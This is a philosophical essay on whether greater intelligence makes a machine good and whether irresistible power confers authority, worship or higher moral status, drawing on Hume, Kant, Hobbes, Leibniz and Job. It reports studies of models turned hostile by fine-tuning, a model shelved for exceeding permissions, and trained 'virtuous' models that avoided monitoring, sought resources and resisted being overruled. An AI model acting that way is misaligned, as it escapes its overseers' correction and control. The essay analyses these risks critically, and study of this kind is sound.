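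Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that the machines people build are likely to have bad goals, or that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Most programmers want machines that do not hurt anyone. If they usually succeed, most clever machines will behave well, even though a clever and dangerous one is possible. Bostrom noted that giving a superintelligent machine a goal of one's choice might be hard in practice. He also thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a claim about what is likely and needs separate evidence.

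### Hume and Kant

People disagreed about whether intelligence brings goodness long before computers existed. Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." On his view, a machine could work out how many people live on Boracay and how much they would suffer if they had to leave, but reasoning alone would never give it a motive to spare them that suffering.

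Kant thought that reason alone can move people to act. He held that a rational agent asks whether everyone could act on the same rule. A machine that reasoned this way could hardly will that every agent remove whoever gets in its way, since it might one day be in the way of a stronger machine. If Kant was right, and if intelligence and rationality grow together, a more intelligent machine should also be morally better.

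But Kant may have used "rational" for something that already includes respect for morality, and a brilliant planner might lack that respect. Bostrom argued that his thesis can therefore hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh those beliefs, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might even plan superbly without having anything we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

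Bostrom added that a machine might plan perfectly yet lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. This makes his thesis easier to defend but less interesting. If ordinary people can understand that it is wrong to drive families from their homes, a machine that cannot understand this has a gap in what most people would call intelligence. Critics of the thesis want to know about a machine without such gaps.

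### The argument from moral truth

Suppose the machine is better than human beings at every kind of thinking, including moral thinking. Philosophers usually call such a mind a superintelligence. One can then argue that it would be good:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. People can discover some of these truths, so a superintelligence would know them too.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motive to do it.
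4. A superintelligence would therefore have a motive to do what is right.

Swinburne argued in a similar way that an all-knowing and perfectly free God must be good. The argument about machines combines moral realism with motivational internalism, and many philosophers accept one without the other. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

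Even if moral truths exist, intelligence may not help anyone find them. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* discusses realists who believe that moral truths lie outside nature. If these truths have no effect on the natural world, our moral intuitions are not evidence of them, and a more intelligent mind would have no more evidence than we do. If we can learn these truths through reason, aliens and intelligent machines should come to agree with us about morality, as we expect them to agree about arithmetic. Philosophers have agreed far less about ethics than about arithmetic, though a realist can attribute this to their limited intelligence.

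The usual objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but does not care about it. A hypothetical example is a professor who writes excellent papers on moral philosophy and gives her friends wise advice, but never feels any inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. A strict internalist can accept that the professor could exist, but says that she is not sincerely judging anything to be wrong. She may be using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or she may not have fully grasped the concept.

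Dung replies that an internalist would have to treat the machine in the same way. It could write a fine essay on the islanders' right to their homes and then remove all the islanders. Internalism implies only that the essay did not express a sincere moral judgement, and the islanders would be no safer for that.

This reply seems right, and it exposes an ambiguity about moral knowledge. If knowing what is right means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence could probably do it, but might not be motivated to act on its answers. If moral knowledge has to include that motive, the argument gives no reason to think that intelligence brings it.

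Dung grants his opponents the strictest form of internalism for the sake of argument. Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or rational in practical matters, and the machine may be neither. Even if a moral judgement did motivate the machine, the motive might be too weak, since the machine could be somewhat reluctant to empty the island and still care more about the sand.

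### Whether a machine would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise another objection to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They reconstruct the usual argument that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity as combining this thesis with the premise that superintelligent machines would be beyond human control. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, to escape our control, whereas a machine that never doubted its goal would have only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

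Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. To outwit humanity, the machine on Boracay would have to think about more than sand, including power stations, governments and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind able to take such a wide view would stop before asking whether counting sand is worth doing. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine that plays the board game Go, their own example, can realize that it will not win if somebody turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

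In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that there is no need to distinguish instrumental from general intelligence. A superintelligence could consider any thought a human can without having to accept it. People can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, but more intelligent people are less likely to believe it. If a machine takes "better" to mean "leading to more wins at Go", it will judge that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

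Häggström also explains why a machine might think about its goal and keep it. The machine needs a standard to judge whether another goal is better, and its only standard is its present goal. If the sand-counter considers protecting the islanders instead, it will calculate which choice leads to a more complete count. Usually that will be to go on counting. Häggström imagines one exception, in which a machine devoted to making paperclips meets a stronger one devoted to ecosystems. The stronger machine offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the weaker one changes its goal, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The weaker machine agrees because this will lead to more paperclips.

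The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, but some more complicated goal, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, and the argument from moral truth denies that a superintelligence could keep a bad one.

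People certainly change what they live for. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not reason ourselves out of. But hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause. They may be able to do this because they care about many things and can give up one for the sake of another. A mind that cared only about sand would have no other goal for which to give it up.

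A real superintelligence may not have a simple goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017) that programmers cannot write out complicated goals in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goals and reason about how they fit together. He also argued that it would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents, including its own later versions. Petersen thought that such reasoning might be ethical reasoning.

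If the programmers had told the machine to look after the beach, it would have to consider what they meant, and it might conclude that they wanted people to enjoy the beach. But working out other people's goals leads to good behaviour only if one already cares about achieving them, or has learned to. A swindler studies what his victims want in order to cheat them. Petersen's argument therefore gives some reason for optimism about machines with complicated goals, but it does not rule out a machine that cares only about counting sand.

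In 2020, the American philosopher Peter Railton cited evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and proposed that people may learn to respond to the moral features of a situation in the course of learning to respond to its other features. If machines learn in the same way, sensitivity to right and wrong might be, in words that Dung quotes, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their intelligence. Dung objects that a machine might have this sensitivity and not care. A torturer, for example, needs to notice what hurts. But Railton did not claim that a wicked superintelligence is impossible. If noticing and caring usually develop together, clever machines might usually be decent. Only evidence about how machines learn can show whether the two develop together in them.

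There are also positions between "any goal" and "only good goals". Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, who has written in defence of the orthogonality thesis, with picturing a mind's goals as drifting while it reflects. The thesis implies that the goals could settle almost anywhere, whereas the argument from moral truth implies that they could settle only on what is truly good. Between these views, there may be a few places where the goals could settle, some much better for us than others. Programmers would then have to start a machine off near a good one.

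### Deep atheism

Carlsmith connects these disputes with religion. He uses "deep atheism" for an attitude he finds in Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that superintelligent machines could kill everyone. Like an ordinary atheist, a deep atheist denies that a good God made the world, but also refuses to assume that nature or intelligence is fundamentally good.

Augustine trusted that whatever exists has some good in it, because a perfect God made everything. Without such a God, Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this. He points to wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and to old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. In his story "Three Worlds Collide", humans meet an intelligent species that eats its own children. These aliens have thought about the practice and approve of it, and their nearest word to "good" means "to eat children".

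On this view, intelligence is just another part of nature. People can use it to see that two of their aims conflict, or that an act will have results they would hate, but it cannot give them aims to start with. Carlsmith compares people who expect machines to reason their way to goodness with believers who trust in God. Some realists expect only that the machines will know what is right, and say they may not care about it. Carlsmith compares such machines to rebellious demons, and the comparison fits Aquinas's demons well, since they also had knowledge without love.

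Deep atheism is a starting expectation, not a proof that machines will be dangerous. Carlsmith observes that what people should expect before looking at the evidence depends partly on what they value. Someone who shakes a box of sand will nearly always be disappointed if they hope for a sandcastle, and satisfied if they only hope to avoid one. Evidence can also quickly outweigh such expectations. Even Yudkowsky trusts human values considerably, because evolution happened to make people who care about love and friendship.

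Carlsmith is drawn to realism. His deepest moral experiences seem to him like perceptions of something already there. But he warns that a view does not become true just because its falsehood would be horrible. Someone who hopes that intelligence will save us should therefore look at how intelligent machines behave.

### What training does to machines

Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for some results and gradually gets better at earning it. Dung points out that the engineers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have become very good at something pointless, scoring points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But a video game poses a narrow range of problems, and Dung leaves open whether just any reward could train a machine to solve the much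 wider range that a superintelligence could.

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have much broader abilities. Engineers train them to predict text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of how to respond. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and did not know about. They then asked it a chosen set of questions about other things, and about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile to human beings or their interests, for instance that machines should enslave people. The original model almost never gave such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code to teach a class on computer security, the effect disappeared.

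In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, a team of philosophers, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), ran a similar experiment in the opposite direction. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model they had trained only to be helpful. On a standard safety test, which includes requests for help with weapons and harassment, more than 90 per cent of its answers were unsafe. The team then wrote four "constitutions", or lists of principles, for the model: one to judge acts by their consequences, one to follow Kantian duties, one to pursue Aristotelian virtue, and one to serve human beings and accept their authority. A larger model rewrote unsafe answers to fit each constitution, and the team fine-tuned copies of the small model on the results.

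Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half about ordinary helpfulness and half about safety. The safety examples covered many topics for some copies, but only harassment or only illegal acts for others. Even the worst of the narrowly trained copies gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Copies whose safety examples covered only illegal acts also became less likely to spread misinformation, although the researchers had removed every example involving it.

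The team also showed the copies 360 statements about ethics and asked whether they would say each one. Copies trained on the consequentialist constitution agreed more with consequentialist statements, and the Kantian copies agreed more with Kantian ones, so the training had apparently done more than teach them to refuse dangerous requests. The results for the obedient copies were less clear. The copies trained on virtue ethics scored highly for it, but this is little evidence that the training changed them, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

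These experiments support the orthogonality thesis only if the models stayed about as capable while their conduct changed. In the 2026 study, all the copies came from one model and learned from the same number of examples, so differences in basic ability are unlikely to explain why some were safer than others. But the main comparisons measured safety and stated beliefs, not skill at mathematics or planning. A model might have lost some ability as its conduct improved. The models were also small, so their answers are limited evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

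The experiments also suggest that goals do not combine as freely in practice as they might in principle. When Betley's team taught a model one bad habit, the model picked up several others, and something similar happened with good habits. Perhaps this is because the people in the writing that models learn from tend to have consistent characters. The results give some support to the idea that moral dispositions occur together, as Aristotle thought the virtues do, but none to the idea that intelligence brings virtue, because the same model could develop either good or bad habits.

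Great ability does not seem to have made every recent model trustworthy. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. According to the report, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions during internal tests. This is only one case, and overstepping instructions is not always wicked. But if the report is right, the model's intelligence was not enough to keep it reliably within bounds.

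### Whether a language model has a character

Some people would say that none of these models is good or bad, because a language model has no character. Anthropic evidently hopes its Claude models can have one, since it published a new constitution for them in 2026 with the aim that Claude should be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

Del Pinal and colleagues favour the persona selection model, a hypothesis that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. A sceptic could accept this and reply that an actor who plays a saint may be a scoundrel at home. The comparison is not quite fair because a language model has no private life in which to act differently, so if it behaved well in every conversation, it is hard to say where a bad character would be found.

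Aristotle's test for virtue is harder to pass because it depends on why someone acts and how settled their disposition is. Saying that it values honesty doesn't show that a model will be honest when that is difficult, and training on 6,000 examples of bad code was enough to change how GPT-4o behaved. People change too, but rarely so much from so small an influence.

For many purposes a weaker sense of "character" is enough. The islanders of Boracay, for example, would mainly need to know what the machine was going to do. Del Pinal and colleagues want models that behave predictably across many situations. If an institute buys an AI agent that its makers advertise as utilitarian, the agent should reliably act like one. A model could have a character in this sense even if it chooses nothing for its own sake.

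### Whether a virtuous machine would be safe

Even a perfectly good superintelligence might be dangerous to human beings. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in 2014. Suppose that pleasure is the only good, and that a superintelligence knows this and acts on it. It might turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so it would use our atoms to make something more efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and human beings would keep the Milky Way. The example shows that what is good could differ from what is good for us, though most people will also take it as a reason to doubt that pleasure is the only good.

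In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on three constitutions. The first described a virtuous agent who pursues excellence with honesty, justice and temperance, and who has autonomy and a sense of its own worth. The second used Aristotle's account of the natural slave to describe an agent that takes its goals from human authorities. The third listed general principles for being helpful and harmless. The researchers ran the main experiments on Mistral-7B and repeated the main results with two larger models.

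The team then looked for two kinds of danger. One was willingness to help people do harm, such as making weapons or harassing someone. The other was attitudes and actions that could threaten humanity if a much more powerful machine showed them, such as seeking more resources, avoiding human monitoring and refusing to give way. The team tested these by questioning models and by putting them in realistic situations where they had to act.

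The virtuous models showed more of these independent attitudes and actions as they received more training. They were also especially good at refusing harmful requests. The obedient models were the least inclined to resist human control but the most willing to help with harm, as one would expect, since a perfectly obedient machine would carry out harmful orders from anyone able to give them.

The experiment does not fully support the study's title. The researchers included autonomy and self-worth in their description of virtue because they think a rational agent needs these to flourish, so it is not very surprising that the models stood up for themselves. Someone with a different idea of virtue could argue that a just and prudent machine would let people switch it off, because it would know that they cannot yet tell whether it is good. A constitution that included this kind of humility might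 produce different results.

Still, the worry extends beyond this constitution to any agent that acts on its own judgement of what is right. Such an agent will sometimes refuse an order, and it may be mistaken when it does. We accept this risk in a doctor because she is one of many and other people can stop her. A superintelligence might be impossible to stop, so its makers would need to be much surer of its judgement before they let it overrule them.

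Greater intelligence would help a machine pursue the goals it already had, whether those were protecting people or counting sand. Nobody has shown that it must also make the sand-counting machine care about people. Most very intelligent machines could still turn out to be good, but the evidence so far suggests that this would depend heavily on how people train them.

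## Whether power gives a right to rule, to worship or to higher moral status

Suppose that a teenager in another universe wrote a program that simulates a world, and that we are conscious people who evolved inside it. She can move a mountain with a keystroke or delete us all. In an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the possibility that we have a maker of this kind, a hacker "in the next universe up".

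Being powerful does not make someone good, but people have often thought that great power entitles someone to be obeyed, to be worshipped, or to have their life count for more than other people's. This section is about whether power alone is enough for any of the three.

### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during their war with Sparta, the Athenians sent a fleet to the small island of Melos, a Spartan colony that had tried to stay out of the war. According to Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, the Athenians and their allies brought 38 ships and about 3,100 heavy infantry. Before attacking, they sent envoys to persuade the Melians to surrender.

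The Athenian envoys said they would not pretend to have a right to their empire. In Richard Crawley's translation of *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, they say that right matters only when neither side can overpower the other. Otherwise, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". According to TheCollector's *Does Might Make Right?*, the Melians answered that they trusted the gods to help them because they were just men fighting unjust ones. The Athenians did not expect the gods to object. In a translation quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, they say that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power.

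The Athenians in this dialogue say that nobody needs a right to do what nobody can prevent. This is different from claiming that might makes right, the view for which people often cite the dialogue. If the Athenians are correct, the Melians would do nothing wrong by resisting, or by conquering Athens if they ever could. The Athenians tell the Melians that they will die unless they surrender, which is the same reason a highwayman gives his victims. Bosworth (2013), in *The humanitarian aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, questions the usual view of the envoys as models of imperial brutality, and they were at least trying to avoid a siege by being frank. The Melians refused to surrender, and after a siege the Athenians killed the grown men and sold the women and children as slaves.

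The Melians also warned Athens that it might one day need the protection of fairness too. This is good advice for a city that can lose a war, but it would give the teenager no reason to be fair, since we could never conquer her.

### Hobbes and irresistible power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had translated Thucydides, did think that the strongest could have a right to rule. He made the argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter available online as Standard Ebooks' *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*:

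1. By nature, before there are any governments, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. Nobody is strong enough to enforce this right. For their own safety, people therefore give it up and agree to obey a sovereign.
3. Someone with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up.
4. God's power is irresistible, so he keeps the right to rule human beings and to make them suffer as he pleases.

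Hobbes insisted that God has the right to rule "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent". In his view, people do not owe God obedience out of gratitude, and God may make them suffer even if they have not sinned.

Hobbes used "natural right" to mean a freedom to act without doing wrong. In his state of nature, you have a right to the apple in my hand, but I have a right to it too, so I don't have to give it to you. Similarly, if God has kept his natural right, he does no wrong by ruling us, but it does not follow that we would do wrong by resisting. In an earlier book, *On the Citizen* (1642), Hobbes said that weak people are obliged to obey God because they fear him and know that resistance is hopeless. Those reasons explain why resisting would be foolish, as it was at Melos, but not why it would be wrong.

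Hobbes's argument applies to anyone with irresistible power, not only to God. He thought no human being had such power, because even a weak man can kill a strong man who is asleep. But a dictator with an army of unbeatable machines, who never had to trust a bodyguard, would meet the condition in the third step, and so would the teenager. By Hobbes's reasoning, sufficiently advanced weapons could give their owner a right to rule everyone. According to Malcolm's *Thomas Hobbes* (2016), many critics accused Hobbes of believing that might is right.

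### Leibniz's devil

In *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (about 1702), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, one of these critics, imagined a world ruled by an invisible, intelligent and very powerful devil who does great harm. People might have to honour this devil to avoid his anger, but he would still be wicked. Leibniz argued that if power were what made God just, we could not distinguish God from such a devil and would have no reason to praise either.

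Leibniz also gave the example of two tyrants of Sicily, a father and son both called Dionysius. The father killed many honest men and stayed in power. The son was less cruel, but he lost his throne and became a schoolteacher in Corinth. If success made actions just, the father's murders would have been more just than anything his son did. Leibniz added that if power made people just, they would be just in proportion to their power, and experience shows that they are not.

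Hobbes could reply that he meant irresistible power, which neither tyrant had. Celi Hirata, who translated Leibniz's essay into Portuguese as *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (2024), points out that Leibniz had once defended this position. At about twenty, he wrote that justice is whatever is useful to the most powerful, but that this is true only of God, because a weaker man can always kill a stronger one. The example of the devil works against this version too, since nobody could resist him either.

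The mature Leibniz thought that justice means the same thing for everyone, including God, although God is perfectly just and people are not. He compared it to arithmetic, where the differences between successive square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16...) are odd numbers (3, 5, 7...) for God and the angels as well as for us. He defined justice as goodness guided by wisdom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* explains that he based justice on reason rather than on the will of any superior, even God's. The role of power was to make what ought to happen actually happen.

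Someone who doubts there are moral truths of this kind will not accept the comparison with arithmetic, but the example of the devil doesn't depend on it. Hobbes would have to say that the devil does no wrong when he tortures a child for fun, simply because nobody can stop him, and few people could believe that.

Believers can base God's authority on something other than power. Hadsell (2025) proposes that God has authority over us because he is our parent. Parents have duties to their children, as Jonas stressed, and need authority to carry them out. Swan (2026) replies in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that this is the wrong model for adults, and that God deals with them mainly through covenants, or agreements. Neither basis would give the teenager much of a claim to authority over us. She has made no agreement with us, and if making us gave her a parent's authority, it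 would also give her a parent's duties.

### A good ruler whom nobody can stop

Suppose the teenager cures our diseases, never bullies anyone, and wants only what is best for us. We might have good reason to do what she says, but some philosophers would still object to her power over us.

In 1996 the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere in someone else's choices at will and with impunity. A gentle master may never whip his slave, but he could do so at any time, and the slave couldn't prevent it. On Pettit's account, having that power is enough for the master to dominate him. One sign of domination is that weaker people flatter and placate stronger ones, whereas people who are free from it can look others in the eye.

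Philosophers of religion have recently applied this account to God and call the result the problem of divine domination. They argue that domination is unjust and that God dominates human beings, so his relationship with them is unjust even if he never harms anyone. Slaves have sometimes run away, rebelled or persuaded lawmakers to free them, but nobody can leave the territory of a God who is everywhere, defeat one who is almighty, or appeal to anyone above him. Job complains of this in the Bible, saying that his accuser is also his judge.

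One reply is that young children cannot resist their parents either, and are better off for it. But a relationship can be both beneficial and unjust. If a slave-owner finds an abandoned child in the woods and keeps her as a slave because any other owner would treat her worse, he still wrongs her, even though she benefits. Most societies also have laws that restrain parents, whereas no law could restrain an almighty God.

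Believers may answer that a perfectly good God could never abuse his power, so nobody is at risk. Those who raise the problem reply that even a good ruler may act against one person's interests for the sake of others, as a parent might take food from one child to feed another. They argue that because we cannot know all of God's reasons, we cannot predict from his goodness what he will do to us. They add that his goodness may make matters worse, because someone who believes God is perfect cannot in good conscience protest.

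This dispute depends on whether someone's own character can count as a restraint on him. Pettit requires a restraint that the weaker party can use, and nobody can use God's goodness against him. But slaves fear even a gentle master largely because they may still be abused. He may lose his temper, go bankrupt, or die and leave them to a cruel son. If God cannot do wrong, these dangers disappear, and so does much of the objection to his power. We would still have no say in what happens to us, which adults reasonably resent even when other people decide well.

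The kind teenager is much more like the gentle master than like God. She may change as she grows up, or her little brother may find her password, so we would have good reason to want some control over the computer even if she had treated us well so far. Her kindness might justify using her power to cure a plague, but it would not entitle her to stop us from ever sharing that power.

### Job's answer

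In the Book of Job, God boasts to Satan about how good Job is, and Satan bets that Job will curse God if he loses everything. God lets Satan kill Job's ten children, destroy his property and cover him with sores. Job's friends tell him he must have sinned. Job knows he has done nothing to deserve this and demands an explanation.

God answers from a whirlwind in chapters 38 to 41. He asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, whether Job can send out lightning, and whether he knows when mountain goats give birth. He asks, "Have you an arm like God?" and describes two huge beasts, Behemoth and Leviathan, that no human can control. In chapter 42 Job withdraws his complaint. God then says that Job spoke rightly about him and the friends did not. He gives Job twice his former property, and Job has ten more children.

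Hobbes read these speeches as support for his own view. God accepts that Job is innocent, never says that he deserved his suffering, and justifies the suffering by describing his own power. In *Answer to Job* (1952), the Swiss psychologist Carl Jung agreed that God appeals to his power but denied that this justifies what he does to Job. He argued that God crushes a man who is morally better than God himself. On Jung's reading, Job stops arguing because he has seen what God is like.

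Other readers think the speeches answer Job. God asks what Job knows as well as what he can do, and describes rain falling on land where nobody lives. Job may learn from this that the world does not exist mainly for people, and that he had been judging the whole of it by what happened to him. Maimonides noticed that the book calls Job upright but not wise, and thought Job learned not to expect God to govern as a human ruler would. The German theologian Rudolf Otto (1917) thought the strange animals make Job feel a wonder that reconciles him, as no argument or threat could have done.

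On these readings, Job might stop complaining without being a coward, because someone who has never governed a world should be slow to say how to do it. But Job's main complaint was that he had not earned his suffering, and God agrees with him about that. The reader knows from the first two chapters that Job suffers because of a bet, but God never mentions it to him. Even Job's surrender is uncertain, since many Bibles have him repent in dust and ashes, but some scholars think the Hebrew means that he is comforted about being dust and ashes.

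If the teenager deleted a man's children to win a bet, she could ask him where he was when she wrote the code. He would have to admit that he did not exist yet and could not have written it, but he would still have grounds for complaint.

### What could make someone worthy of worship

Hobbes treated worship as the outward sign of honour, and honour as a high opinion of someone's power and goodness. He wrote that goodness inspires love and power inspires hope and fear. If he was right, someone who worships a being only for its power leaves out half of what worship expresses. Hobbes also explained that human rulers enjoy worship because people who see others worshipping a man suppose he is powerful and obey him more readily, which makes him more powerful.

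Bayne and Nagasawa (2006), in *The grounds of worship*, doubt that anyone can define worship exactly. People who worship something usually feel awe and reverence towards it. They also usually believe it is holy, more powerful than they are in some way, and morally better than they are. Devil-worshippers presumably don't believe the devil is morally better than they are, so perhaps what they do only resembles worship.

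Bayne and Nagasawa distinguish between what it is reasonable to worship and what we have a duty to worship. It is reasonable to admire Michelangelo's *David*, but a tourist who walks past it has done nothing wrong. Most believers think we have a duty to worship God, and Bayne and Nagasawa ask what could create that duty.

The duty might come from gratitude, because God made us. They raise four objections to this:

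- If there were thinking beings whom God had not made, they would have no duty to worship him, though most believers would say that they had one.
- Being created may not benefit anyone, since people who were never created would not exist to be worse off.
- Some people have lives so miserable that they have little to be grateful for, unless an afterlife makes up for it.
- We also depend on our parents and friends, and nobody thinks that we ought to worship them.

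The second objection seems the weakest, since someone who enjoys her life can sensibly be glad to have it. But a duty to give thanks is much less than a duty to worship.

The duty to worship might instead come from God's excellence, because no being could be greater or better. This would explain why nobody has to worship a parent, but not why we have no duty to worship very excellent people a little. *Worship and threshold obligations* defends the possibility of basing the duty on excellence. As its title suggests, a duty can begin at a threshold. In many countries, for example, people who earn less than a certain amount owe no income tax. Even so, believers would have to say where the threshold is and why crossing it creates a duty. Answering another critic, Bayne and Nagasawa (2007) concluded that believers still have to explain where the duty comes from.

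Neither proposal relies on power alone. A maker who gave us miserable lives would show as much power as one who gave us happy lives, but would earn no gratitude. Excellence requires goodness and other perfections as well as great power.

### Whether a simulator would be a god

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers asked whether someone who had simulated our world would be a god. Such a simulator, who might be a teenager, would have some of the attributes that Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally give to God, or something close to them, but would lack others.

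| Attribute | God | The teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Made our world | Yes, from nothing | Yes, with a computer that somebody else built |
| Power over our world | Unlimited | Almost unlimited while the computer works |
| Power everywhere else | Unlimited | No more than other teenagers have |
| Knowledge | Knows everything | Can look up any fact about us, but may not have bothered |
| Dependence | Depends on nothing | Needs food, sleep and electricity |
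| Goodness | Perfect | Unknown |

Her power over us is technological, so she could sell it. If she sold the computer to a neighbour, he would acquire everything in the second row of the table without any change in his character. It would be odd if buying the computer also gave him a claim to our worship.

We would have little reason to expect kindness from a teenager who ran our simulation. In a review of *Reality+*, Appleyard remarks that a geek who ran our world might get bored and delete us. Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at 25 per cent or more. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, the American philosopher Schwitzgebel puts it between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but still finds that high enough to worry about, because our world might then end at the whim of beings who do not care about us. In *If We're Living in a Simulation, the Gods Might Be Crazy* (2024),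 he adds that a simulated world would probably be less orderly than one that depended on a benevolent God. Cannon would expect makers this advanced to be compassionate, but the teenager may have borrowed her parents' computer rather than developed the technology herself.

Chalmers imagined a simulator who made us and is all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. He still would not call her a god, because he thinks a god must be worthy of worship and that she is not. *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God* quotes his more basic reason: "I do not think any being is worthy of worship."

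If no being is worthy of worship, then God isn't either, and the simulator adds nothing to the argument. Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, thinks that the simulation hypothesis challenges belief in a personal and omnipotent creator, and it does at least require believers to say how God differs from a powerful programmer. Believers can answer that Chalmers has left out the attribute that matters, which is that God depends on nothing. Even a perfect simulator may depend on a universe she did not make, whereas God, in their view, is what everything depends on, including her. But independence is a different attribute from power over us, so if God's independence makes him worthy of worship, his power over us does not do so by itself.

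### Who would count for more

Even if the teenager has no right to our obedience or worship, she might think her life matters more than ours. Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests or claims count for their own sake. Most people think a human has more of it than a mouse. If technology could make people as superior to us as we are to mice, perhaps they would have higher moral status than we do.

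Suppose that a hospital has two patients in pain and one dose of painkiller. One patient is an ordinary man. The other is a woman with a greatly enhanced brain. The doctor might give her the dose for any of three reasons:

- She has a stronger interest, because her richer mind makes her pain twice as bad as his.
- She has higher status, so her pain counts for more than his even if both hurt equally.
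- She is morally better, because she gives her money to orphans and he robs them.

A doctor acting on the first reason treats the patients as equals, and would give the dose to the man if his pain were worse. Only the second reason implies that one patient has higher moral status than the other. Most doctors would reject the third, since they treat patients the same way whatever their character.

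People can easily confuse the first two reasons because they can lead to the same decision. Suppose, as a simplification, that the strength of a claim is the being's status *s* multiplied by the strength of its interest *i*:

$$\text{strength of claim} = s \times i$$

An ordinary man with a status of 1 and a pain of 5 has a claim of 5. A woman has a claim of 10 if she has the same status and a pain of 10, or the same pain and a status of 2. But only the higher status would still put her first if she and the man had identical headaches.

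In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan denied that enhancement would raise anyone's moral status. He defended a threshold view, on which any being that can give reasons, respond to them and answer for what it does is a person, and all persons have equal status. Someone who reasons better than others is therefore not more of a person. Buchanan did worry that enhanced people might fail to respect the rights of the unenhanced, who would still be their equals.

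Another American philosopher, Jeff McMahan, pointed out a difficulty for this view the same year in "Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement". People usually justify ranking humans above mice by citing humans' greater mental capacities. It then seems arbitrary to say that even greater capacities would make no difference to moral status. If they did make a difference, beings with such capacities could have a higher moral status than ours.

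Higher moral status could affect who may be harmed. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person and use his organs to save two others, though many accept that scientists may kill mice to save people. If there were beings with higher status than ours, killing people to save them might be acceptable too. In "Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status" (2013), the philosopher Thomas Douglas rejected Buchanan's reply to this worry. He accepted that ordinary people might lose some of their protection if higher beings existed. But he argued that the higher beings would gain protection, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse.

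The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar also thought beings with higher status are possible, but he concluded in a 2013 article that it would be wrong to create them. Buchanan had asked what capacity could set them above persons. Agar answered that we may be unable to imagine it, as a mouse cannot imagine what sets us above mice. He feared that such beings might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for very large benefits, as we use animals in medical research. The people sacrificed would have a serious complaint, whereas beings that were never created would have none.

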